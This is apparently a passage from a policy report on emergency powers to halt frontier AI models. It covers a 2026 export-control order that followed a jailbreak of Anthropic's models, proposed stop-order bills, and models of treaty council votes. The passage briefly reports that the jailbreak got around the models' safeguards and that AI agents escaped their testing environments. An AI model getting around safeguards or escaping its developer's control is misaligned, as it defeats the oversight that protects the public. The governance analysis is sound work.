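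The 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies, so a company must argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, brought such a case on 23 June. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. No court ruled on the order, so Commerce could use the same legal theory again.

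### A real flaw and no better tool

The defence of the order depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Mayer Brown questions much of the legal reasoning but accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

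Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models. It reported that several less capable ones could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the attack demonstration. If these results are right, the way around the safeguards was real but gave attackers almost nothing new, and the order was a false alarm.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which lost business. Kessler told Congress that the government had done its own evaluation and that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is awkward for the government, although strong safeguards can still have one dangerous flaw.

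Even critics of the order concede that Commerce had few alternatives. Just Security suggests that Commerce may have to keep issuing private, one-off directives unless the government accepts broader safety rules. The European Commission, by contrast, can request withdrawals under a law written for general-purpose models. The argument that Commerce had few alternatives is convincing for 12 June but weaker for the weeks that followed. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce could publish a temporary control with technical criteria, which would apply to all developers.

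Using export controls also did harm that a power designed for such emergencies could have avoided. Until 26 June, the order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, and those employees may have included researchers needed to fix the flaw. Americans lost access too, although the order did not ban them from using the models. Export controls would work even less well against a dangerous training run, because a company could continue the run in the United States with American staff and export nothing.

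The lack of published criteria encouraged suspicions about the government's motives. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and its head, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc" form of licensing. However, OpenAI also faced government reviews of a new model that month. A published standard would have let outsiders check whether officials treated the two companies alike.

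### The voluntary scheme

Ten days before the order against Anthropic's models, President Trump had rejected compulsory licensing in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Signed on 2 June, it directed officials to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days. Under the scheme, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

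The scheme's threshold is based on a model's skill at cyberattacks instead of its training compute. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet it, using a classified testing process. A developer can ask officials whether a model qualifies but, unlike with a FLOP threshold, cannot calculate the answer in advance. But this kind of test could catch a dangerous model trained with little compute.

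The executive order gives nobody the power to stop a model, and it says that nothing in its section on the scheme authorises mandatory licensing. But it leaves government departments' existing powers intact, so it did not prevent Commerce from using export controls. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

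The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly completed the scheme in early August but did not publish it. In early November, *The Information* reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it.

### Two proposals without an emergency power

The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It probably predates the order against Anthropic, because Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* dates Obernolte's move in Congress to 4 June.

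Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, though he opposes passing it unchanged. The draft would require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and licensed private auditors would judge whether the plans are adequate. Some of its wording comes almost verbatim from SB 53, a 2025 California law that covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department and CAISI would write the detailed rules.

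Bullock's list of the draft's provisions on catastrophic risk includes no power to order a company to stop or alter a model, and so no time limit on such an order or review of it. He also finds it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's precautions inadequate. CAISI could penalise a company for failing to hire an auditor, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice. Bullock opposes the draft mainly because it would block state laws on AI development for three years.

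OpenAI's federal blueprint has three parts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It would turn the Californian law and similar measures from New York and Illinois into federal law that overrides the states, strengthen CAISI as the government's main evaluator of frontier models, and prepare society for attacks that use AI, but none of these is an emergency power.

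If Congress copied California's law, the threshold would be 10^26 operations. Only California's legislature can change that figure, and the state's technology department advises it each year. The law relies on disclosure and fines, and doesn't let any official halt a model. If something like the June jailbreak happened under either proposal, the government would have better information but would still need authority from another source to act.

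### The FRONTIER Act's stop orders

Obernolte's next bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated 22 July, does contain a stop power. It would require auditors to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be a listed type, such as a model helping somebody make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

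The procedure has five steps.

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must then disclose the information behind the order, show that adequate evidence supports it, and decide within 30 days of the request.
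4. The Secretary may issue a final order lasting 90 days, with written findings.
5. The Secretary may renew it for up to 90 days at a time, each time with a new finding based on current facts.

If the Secretary hasn't decided the developer's case by day 45, the provisional order lapses and no final order can replace it. The Secretary also can't issue another provisional order on the same facts, whereas under MIRI's drafts a Director-General can reissue a lapsed change. Congress receives a copy of each order within three days but has no vote.

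The hearing has limited independence because the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, judges the Secretary's own order. Until the order becomes final, courts can review only constitutional claims against it. A federal court in Washington can then overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison. The emergency section provides no compensation for a mistaken order.

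The Secretary could restrict a model for particular users or purposes, or until the developer adds a safeguard. In June, this would have allowed an order limited to Fable 5's cybersecurity functions, without having to sort customers by nationality. An order would normally also cover altered versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it might not stop an unconnected company that had already collected the outputs.

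The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the figure at least every two years and could raise it by regulation, with at least 180 days' notice, but could not lower it. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill had the opposite fault, since its yearly review could only tighten thresholds.

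This is a serious weakness. If training efficiency triples each year, then in two years a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could match one that needs 10^26 today. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, 10^24 FLOP would be enough. Obernolte may have wanted to reassure small developers that the law would never expand to cover them. That is reasonable for paperwork requirements, but not for a power meant for catastrophes.

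The stop power has the same limit. After a discovery as large as the transformer, a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP models with 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Secretary could not use the Act to stop the new model.

The Act would also be the only lawful way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This provision seems aimed at letters like the one Anthropic received. Commerce might get around it by giving a different reason, such as the risk of diversion to foreign spies. Because the rule protects only models above the threshold, officials could still take ad hoc action against smaller ones.

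### ARI's 72 hours

In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint that would bring in the courts much sooner. It applies to developers that have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year and have either trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP or begun training one meant to reach that figure. ARI wants the regulator to review the compute threshold regularly and change it when it becomes a worse guide to capability. Eventually, ARI would define frontier models by what they can do.

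ARI's spending test would interfere less with a lower compute threshold than the test in California's SB 1047, which depended on the cost of a single model. Under ARI's test, a company that spends $100 million across many runs stays covered even if each run becomes cheap. But a newcomer that used a new method to train one powerful model for $15 million would not be covered.

ARI describes its stop power as a "residual emergency authority" for dangers that the ordinary standards did not anticipate. Named senior officials, advised by technical staff, could temporarily halt development, internal use or release. They could also order specific precautions or recall a model. An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

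If the government did so, the order would stay in force during an expedited court review, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the losing side could appeal. ARI leaves the length of the period to legislators. A justified order could lapse if the period were too short for a judge to understand the evidence, while a long period could keep a weak order in force for weeks without a ruling.

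The blueprint is also meant to make emergency orders rare. Developers would have to write conditions for stopping into their safety plans, and should halt work while anyone disputes whether a precaution is adequate. Under that rule, Anthropic might have had to withdraw Fable 5 because of the disagreement over its safeguards, without a government order. ARI would need to specify who may start such a dispute, or a competitor could use one to delay a rival's release. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

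| | June 2026 order | FRONTIER Act | ARI blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models within reach | Two named models | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Models of developers that meet the compute and spending tests |
| Ground for acting | Diversion to foreign military intelligence | Imminent catastrophic risk | Present or imminent severe harm |
| Who acts | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | Named senior officials |
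| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | 72 hours unless the government goes to court |
| Earliest ordinary court review | At once, but on narrow grounds | When the order becomes final | When the government asks for an extension |

The June order would have been very different under the two proposals. Commerce sent its letter on a Friday evening, so ARI's 72-hour limit would have expired at 5:21 pm on Monday 15 June. The government would have had to file a court case by then, and a judge would have weighed Sacks's account of the jailbreak against Anthropic's.

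Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order served on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July. Lutnick withdrew the actual order after 18 days, so the dispute might again have ended before any court could hear it. But Anthropic would have known what it had to do to get the order lifted, and would have received the government's reasons and evidence if it had asked for a hearing.

### After the November elections

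Support for a purpose-built stop power grew over the summer, after AI agents broke out of their testing environments. In August, Rep. Lieu's office cited those incidents in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) to argue for a new law.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* argues that strong AI legislation has become much more likely but would still need President Trump's signature.

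The FRONTIER Act belongs to the outgoing Congress, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it unless it becomes law before 3 January. The Great American AI Act was a discussion draft when Bullock assessed it, and OpenAI's and ARI's blueprints are recommendations that legislators would have to turn into bills. A new version of the FRONTIER Act could easily let the Under Secretary lower the threshold. Its rule against improvised orders may be harder to pass, because it would take away a power that Trump's administration has already used, and if he vetoed it, two thirds of each house would have to vote to override him.

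## How voting rules and time limits decide what survives a deadlock

Most of these laws and drafts let somebody act quickly. They differ more in what has to happen for the measure to last.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Expiry date | Confirmation vote | Default outcome | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's 2023 treaty draft | None | Yearly conference | None | Voting rule not stated | Old threshold stays | None |
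| MIRI, September 2025 | Inaction poses a security risk | Director-General | 30 days | Majority of council members voting | Change lapses | None for developers |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Inaction poses a security risk | Director-General | 30 days | United States and China must both approve | Change lapses | None for developers |
| EU AI Act, new threshold | Change in the state of the art | European Commission | None | None, but Parliament or Council may object | Change takes effect | EU courts |
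| EU AI Act, withdrawal of a model | "Necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | None | None | Measure stands | Hearing, then EU courts |
| EU short-selling rules | Cross-border threat to markets | ESMA's board | 3 months, renewable | The same board renews | Measure lapses | EU courts |
| Chemical weapons inspection | A member's request | Requesting state | 84 hours on site | Three quarters of the council can stop it | Inspection goes ahead | Council checks for abuse |
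| 2024 model bill, new threshold | Administrator's judgement | Administrator | None | None, but Congress may disapprove | Change stands | Courts, on narrow grounds |
| 2024 model bill, emergency orders | Security risk from AI | Administrator, then President | 2 months, then up to a year | President, then Congress | Orders lapse | Courts |
| June 2026 order | Possible use by foreign military intelligence | Secretary of Commerce | None | None | Order stands | Courts, on narrow grounds |
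| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | None | Order lapses | Hearing, then a court |
| ARI blueprint | Severe harm that the standards did not anticipate | Named officials | 72 hours | A court must extend it | Order lapses | Court, with appeal |

If nobody acts, a measure ends on its expiry date, or continues if it has none. Drafters who include or omit an expiry date therefore also choose which side wins a deadlock.

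### A model of the vote

A simple model shows how much the voting rule matters. Suppose an official has lowered a threshold, and all council members attend and vote independently on whether to keep the change, with no abstentions. Each member supports the change with probability 0.8 if it is justified and 0.2 if it was prompted by a false alarm. These probabilities are invented, so the comparison between rules matters more than any single result.

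The chance that at least k of n members vote a particular way is

P = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

where p is the chance that one member votes that way, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members from n.

If both members of a two-person council must approve, a justified change survives with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and a false alarm with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If eight members of a fifteen-person council must approve, the probabilities are 99.6% and 0.4%.

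Now suppose a change stays in force unless twelve of the fifteen members vote to end it, just as chemical weapons inspections go ahead unless three quarters of the council object. In a false alarm, each member votes to end the change with probability 0.8. The chance of at least twelve such votes is 64.8%, so the change stays in force about 35% of the time.

| Rule | Justified change survives | False alarm survives |
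|---|---|---|
| Both of two members must approve | 64% | 4% |
| Eight of fifteen must approve | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Twelve of fifteen must vote to end it | over 99.99% | 35% |
| Both of two members must vote to end it | 96% | 36% |

The fifteen-member majority makes both errors rarer because individual mistakes tend to cancel out, an effect the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785. Under unanimity, extra members make it harder to keep a justified change. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states may join the United States and China on their council. In MIRI's 2026 summary, the council still acts by unanimous consensus. A justified change would survive 51% of the time with three members and 33% of the time with five.

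If opponents boycott votes under MIRI's September draft whenever that helps them, a change needs ten supporters instead of eight. In the model, this lowers the chance that a justified change survives from 99.6% to 94%.

### What blocs do to the majority

Governments rarely vote independently. If eight of the fifteen members always vote together, they form a majority by themselves. A justified change then survives 80% of the time and a false alarm survives 20% of the time, as if one member decided alone. False alarms survive five times as often as they do in the two-member council.

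If a fifteen-member council splits into blocs of seven behind Washington and Beijing, with one unattached member, it works like a council of three, because any two of them make a majority. A justified change survives if all three support it (0.8³ = 0.512) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), which adds up to 90%. A false alarm survives 10% of the time. If ending a change takes twelve votes, both blocs have to agree, so the council works like a council of two in which both members must vote to end a change. A justified change then survives 96% of the time and a false alarm 36%.

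Members who all rely on the same evidence can also make the same mistake. Under the September draft, one misleading briefing from the Director-General could sway all fifteen members. A second, independent source of evidence might improve decisions more than extra seats.

The model also assumes that members vote according to what they believe about the danger. A government whose companies stand to lose most may oppose a limit that it privately thinks is justified. If one of two governments supports justified changes 80% of the time and the other 30%, 24% of them survive under a unanimity rule.

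### Ackerman's rising majorities

An expiry date forces a vote, but a majority that likes a measure can keep renewing it. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, proposed making renewal progressively harder. The executive could act alone for a week if the legislature was sitting, or two weeks at most if it was not. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later extension 80%.

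| Vote | Share required | Votes on a council of fifteen | Chance that a justified change passes | Votes on a council of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | More than half | 8 | 99.6% | 2 |
| Second | 60% | 9 | 98% | 2 |
| Third | 70% | 11 | 84% | 2 |
| Fourth and later | 80% | 12 | 65% | 2 |

Ackerman gives several reasons for the rising vote requirement. Regular votes remind everyone that the regime is temporary. An executive that will need the opposition's support in six months has a reason to use its powers mildly now. Legislators who doubt the emergency can support it at first, when opposing it would look reckless, and point to that earlier support when they later vote to end it. He also wants opposition members to control the committees that oversee the emergency, because a government that has detained innocent people will be tempted to hide it.

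The rising vote requirement changes nothing on a council of two, because even a simple majority needs both votes. Such a council could make renewals more demanding only by other means, such as shortening extensions or requiring new evidence each time.

On a council of fifteen, the requirement is about as hard to satisfy by the fourth vote as unanimity between two members. A justified change would survive all four votes 53% of the time if members made up their minds afresh at each vote, and 65% of the time if nobody ever changed their mind, because a change with twelve supporters passes every vote.

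MIRI's September draft would need another amendment before rising majorities could work, because its ordinary procedure lets a simple majority of the council change a threshold permanently. A Director-General who expected to fall short of nine votes at the second renewal could propose the same threshold as an ordinary change and win with eight. Rising majorities would make more sense for the agency's power to pause a whole class of training runs, which has no expiry date.

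Ackerman's emergency powers also serve a different purpose. He argues that terrorism does not threaten the existence of established democracies, and that emergency powers should briefly reassure a frightened public and then end. A more efficient training method would remain available after six months, so if the council lowered a threshold because of one, it would still need the lower figure when the requirement reached twelve votes. The rising requirement would then serve mainly as a deadline for adopting the figure through the ordinary procedure, and that deadline would be useful only if the procedure worked.

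### The critics

Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet had proposed an almost opposite solution, in which officials who believe they must break the law in a crisis do so openly and face legal liability afterwards unless the public ratifies what they did. This keeps bad precedents out of the law. Ackerman replies that officials who treat lawbreaking as a virtue may stir up more panic and use it to stay in power. The Commerce Department avoided both schemes in its June 2026 order against Anthropic's models by stretching an existing law, so it neither admitted a breach nor needed ratification.

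Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, object to the search for a special set of emergency rules. They call Ackerman's essay brave, but place it in a long line of elaborate attempts to let governments do what an emergency seems to require without distorting the constitution, and they doubt that any such attempt can succeed. Ackerman answered his critics in *This Is Not a War* (2004), defending his scheme as protection against a permanent loss of rights.

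Vermeule (2006) objects in *Self-Defeating Proposals* that if presidents are as hard to restrain as Ackerman believes, Congress is unlikely to pass or enforce a law that restrains them. The objection is also fairly strong against AI treaties. A government that would accept rising majority requirements, and obey when it lost a vote, would probably have used the emergency power carefully anyway. But governments often accept rules before they know whom the rules will hurt, and Congress did pass the National Emergencies Act in 1976. Ackerman calls that law a first step, though he thinks it needs radical revision.

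### Separating the person who declares from the person who acts

Ackerman drew partly on the Roman Republic. In a crisis, the Senate could propose that the two consuls, who headed the government, appoint a dictator. The consul who made the appointment could not choose himself, so he had a strong reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator served for at most six months, could not renew the term, and depended on the Senate for money. By Ackerman's count, there were about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none stayed past his term.

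Ackerman does not recommend copying this, because he thinks a modern country would be foolish to replace an experienced leader during an emergency. The incentive is still worth having. The Director-General in MIRI's proposal and the Secretary of Commerce under the FRONTIER Act each declare the emergency and set the new limit. A treaty could instead require a panel of scientists, who would gain no power from the decision, to find that an emergency exists before the Director-General could act. But the panel might split, and the deadlock would then come at the start of the emergency instead of the end.

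### The 2022 mpox declaration

At the World Health Organization (WHO), the Director-General alone decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", after consulting a committee of experts. On 23 June 2022 the committee agreed that the spread of monkeypox, now called mpox, was not yet such an emergency, although three members thought it was and eleven did not. Countries had reported 3,040 cases by then.

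The committee met again on 21 July, with 15 of its 16 members taking part, and reached no consensus (WHO, 2022). Nine opposed a declaration and six favoured one, according to CPHI Online's *WHO declares monkeypox a global health emergency in split vote*. Two days later, with more than 16,000 reported cases in 75 countries and territories, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency anyway. EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* (2022) reports that no Director-General had done this without the committee's endorsement since the system was created in 2005.

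At the press conference, Tedros said that the committee does not formally vote, because it gives advice and he decides (WHO, 2022, transcript). Mike Ryan, who ran the WHO's emergencies programme, argued that Tedros was not going against the committee, since it had reached no consensus. That is correct under the rules, but it plays down the fact that most members had advised against a declaration. Because the committee by custom seeks consensus, their majority view did not count as its advice. When an advisory body must agree unanimously, the official has more freedom if its members are divided.

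The same split would have had different results under other voting rules. Under MIRI's September draft, the nine opponents could have ended an emergency change, because that took only six of fifteen votes. If it had taken twelve, they would have been three votes short.

The WHO Director-General's temporary recommendations to governments expire automatically after three months unless he renews them (ASIL, *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)*). In October 2022, the emergency committee for mpox advised that the emergency was continuing, and Director-General Tedros agreed and issued revised recommendations (PAHO, 2022). That emergency ended on 11 May 2023, after 292 days (WHO, *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee*). A second mpox emergency ran from August 2024 to September 2025, with three updated sets of recommendations (WHO, *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024*).

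The WHO remained involved after the expiry. The regulations also allow "standing recommendations" for long-term risks, with no limit on how long they last. Tedros issued some for mpox after the first emergency and chose to give them an end date. As with ESMA's lower reporting threshold, a measure with a strict time limit continued under another procedure with a looser one.

The committee's change of mind suggests that Tedros was right to act early, though some members may have been reluctant to cancel an emergency already under way. If he had needed the committee's approval, the declaration might have come three months later. After a discovery as large as the transformer, a three-month delay would give sixteen unmonitored H100s nearly enough time to train a model at the lowered limit.

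The comparison with the WHO is limited because governments may ignore its recommendations, so a false alarm does them little harm. An official who can ban training has more authority to demand compliance and needs a stronger check.

### Do international bodies keep emergency powers?

The WHO's Director-General has this power because of an earlier emergency. *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) examines three cases in which international bodies exceeded their normal authority in a crisis.

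- During the SARS outbreak of 2003, the WHO issued travel warnings without the consent of the places concerned, and publicly criticised China. It had no mandate to do either. Members wrote an emergency procedure into its rules in 2005.
- After the 2001 attacks, the UN Security Council imposed general counter-terrorism duties on every country, in effect passing laws for the world. Those duties were still in place in 2019, and the Council had used the same method again in 2004, 2014 and 2017.
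- In the euro crisis, the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund gained extensive control over the budgets of indebted states. EU governments amended their treaties to allow a permanent bailout fund with strict conditions.

In all three cases, temporary powers became lasting. Kreuder-Sonnen attributes this partly to voting rules. International bodies often need unanimity or a large majority to change anything, so an emergency measure is hard to repeal once it exists. Any permanent member of the Security Council, for example, can veto the repeal of anything the Council has ordered. Powerful states also tend to be the ones that wanted the measure.

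In his later book, which he summarises in *International Organizations' Emergency Powers* (E-International Relations), he found that members sometimes take the powers back. The Security Council had also blacklisted suspected terrorists, who had no way to challenge their listing. It accepted limits on the practice after years of protest and court rulings that began in 2008. The WHO accepted new restrictions after critics accused it of overreacting to swine flu, which turned out to be relatively mild. Of the four episodes he describes at these two bodies, two ended with powers kept and two with powers cut back.

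He attributes the difference to which side can argue more convincingly that the measure is proportionate. Emergency powers last when people still feel the danger, when the measures visibly work, and when they do not violate individual rights. A lower compute threshold would do well on individual rights, because it falls mainly on states and companies. It would do badly on visible results, because if the limit prevents a catastrophe, its opponents can say that none would have happened anyway.

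Vabulas (2020), reviewing Kreuder-Sonnen's *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), asks whether some of these lasting powers are simply reforms, since keeping an emergency procedure may be sensible if the ordinary one had failed. She also notes that the public often complains that international bodies do too little in a crisis, and she would like to see research on emergencies in which they failed to act. The lack of such cases is a serious gap. Kreuder-Sonnen's cases show that emergency powers can persist, but they can't show how often, because he studied bodies that had already acted.

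*WHO decides on the exception?*, by Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, describes an "emergency trap", in which simply having emergency powers leaves a body with fewer obstacles to treating new problems as emergencies. A Director-General who can change a threshold in a day with emergency powers, but needs months under the ordinary procedure, would also be tempted to treat new problems as emergencies.

For compute treaties, the most useful finding is that a veto's effect depends on whether emergency measures continue or lapse by default. In the Security Council, a measure continues until the members repeal it, so a veto preserves it. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an emergency change lapses unless both governments confirm it, so a veto ends it. The persistence that Kreuder-Sonnen found would therefore be a good guide to emergency changes under that draft only if negotiators rewrote it so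 that changes continued until repealed.

### Should tightening be easier than loosening?

The main argument for unequal rules is that a trained model may be impossible to recall, whereas a regulator can lift an unnecessary limit. A less obvious argument is that gains in training efficiency loosen any fixed compute limit over time, so leaving a limit unchanged gradually corrects one that is too strict but worsens one that is too loose. If efficiency triples each year, a limit that starts 7.2 times too strict becomes about right after 1.8 years, while one that starts 7.2 times too loose is 65 times too loose after two years.

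Scher and colleagues use similar reasoning to choose their thresholds. They say that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities and that setting a threshold too high could do massive harm, so the figure should be conservative.

Opponents can answer that mistakes accumulate when a rule is easier to tighten than to loosen. If false alarms survive 35% of the time, six of them would leave about two unnecessary cuts in force. Two cuts by a factor of 7.2 would lower a ban's threshold from 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, barely above the level at which monitoring begins. Drift would take more than three and a half years to undo that, and in the meantime the ban might prevent someone from training a model that would help doctors.

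Rules that make a limit harder to lift than to impose may also discourage the action they are meant to encourage, because they give governments a reason to oppose the limit at the start or to stay out of the treaty. Officials also cannot always tell whether a change tightens or loosens the rules. If a regulator raised the training threshold but began counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, some developers would face a stricter rule and others a looser one.

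These objections are stronger against one-way reviews than against one-way emergency powers. The reviews in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill and the FRONTIER Act work in opposite directions, and each can leave an obvious error uncorrected. An emergency clause, by contrast, skips the usual scrutiny, and loosening can nearly always wait for the ordinary procedure. When it cannot, as when a hospital urgently needs a particular model, exempting that model would be safer than raising the limit for everyone.

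### Letting a limit stand until members lift it

A council could go further and keep an emergency tightening in force until its members agree to end it. On a council of two, this raises the survival rate of justified changes from 64% to 96% and that of false alarms from 4% to 36%. Both rates rise by 32 percentage points, so if half of all emergency changes are justified, the new default is better whenever a missed emergency does more harm than a false alarm. If only one in ten is justified, a missed emergency must do more than nine times as much harm for the new default to be better.

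Anyone who shares MIRI's fear of extinction should find that test easy to pass. The case is much weaker on a council of fifteen independent members, because a majority vote already keeps almost every justified change. Requiring twelve votes to end a measure would save another 0.4% of justified changes and let through about 35% of false alarms. If real emergencies and false alarms are equally likely, missing an emergency would have to do 82 times as much harm as a false alarm to justify that requirement. Reversing the default therefore helps most on the small council, although that is also where governments would like it least.

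Their reluctance would be reasonable, because either government could keep an emergency limit on the other indefinitely. The government whose companies were behind would gain most, since a lower limit would stop its rival from pulling further ahead. It might refuse to lift the limit long after it stopped believing there was a danger, as permanent members of the Security Council can block the repeal of a measure that suits them. A Director-General who foresaw this might hesitate to use the power even in a real emergency.

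A time limit could reduce these risks. Suppose an emergency tightening lasted ninety days unless both governments agreed to end it sooner, and continued after that only if both approved. Neither government could then end it early or extend it on its own.

Ninety days would also give both governments time to learn more, because the statistical method that Ho and colleagues tested is too slow to detect a sudden acceleration within thirty days. If better evidence raised each government's chance of judging correctly from 80% to 95%, a vote that required both to approve would keep 90% of justified changes and only one false alarm in 400. But every false alarm would restrict training for three months, and a government that refused to look at the evidence could still end a justified limit on day 90.
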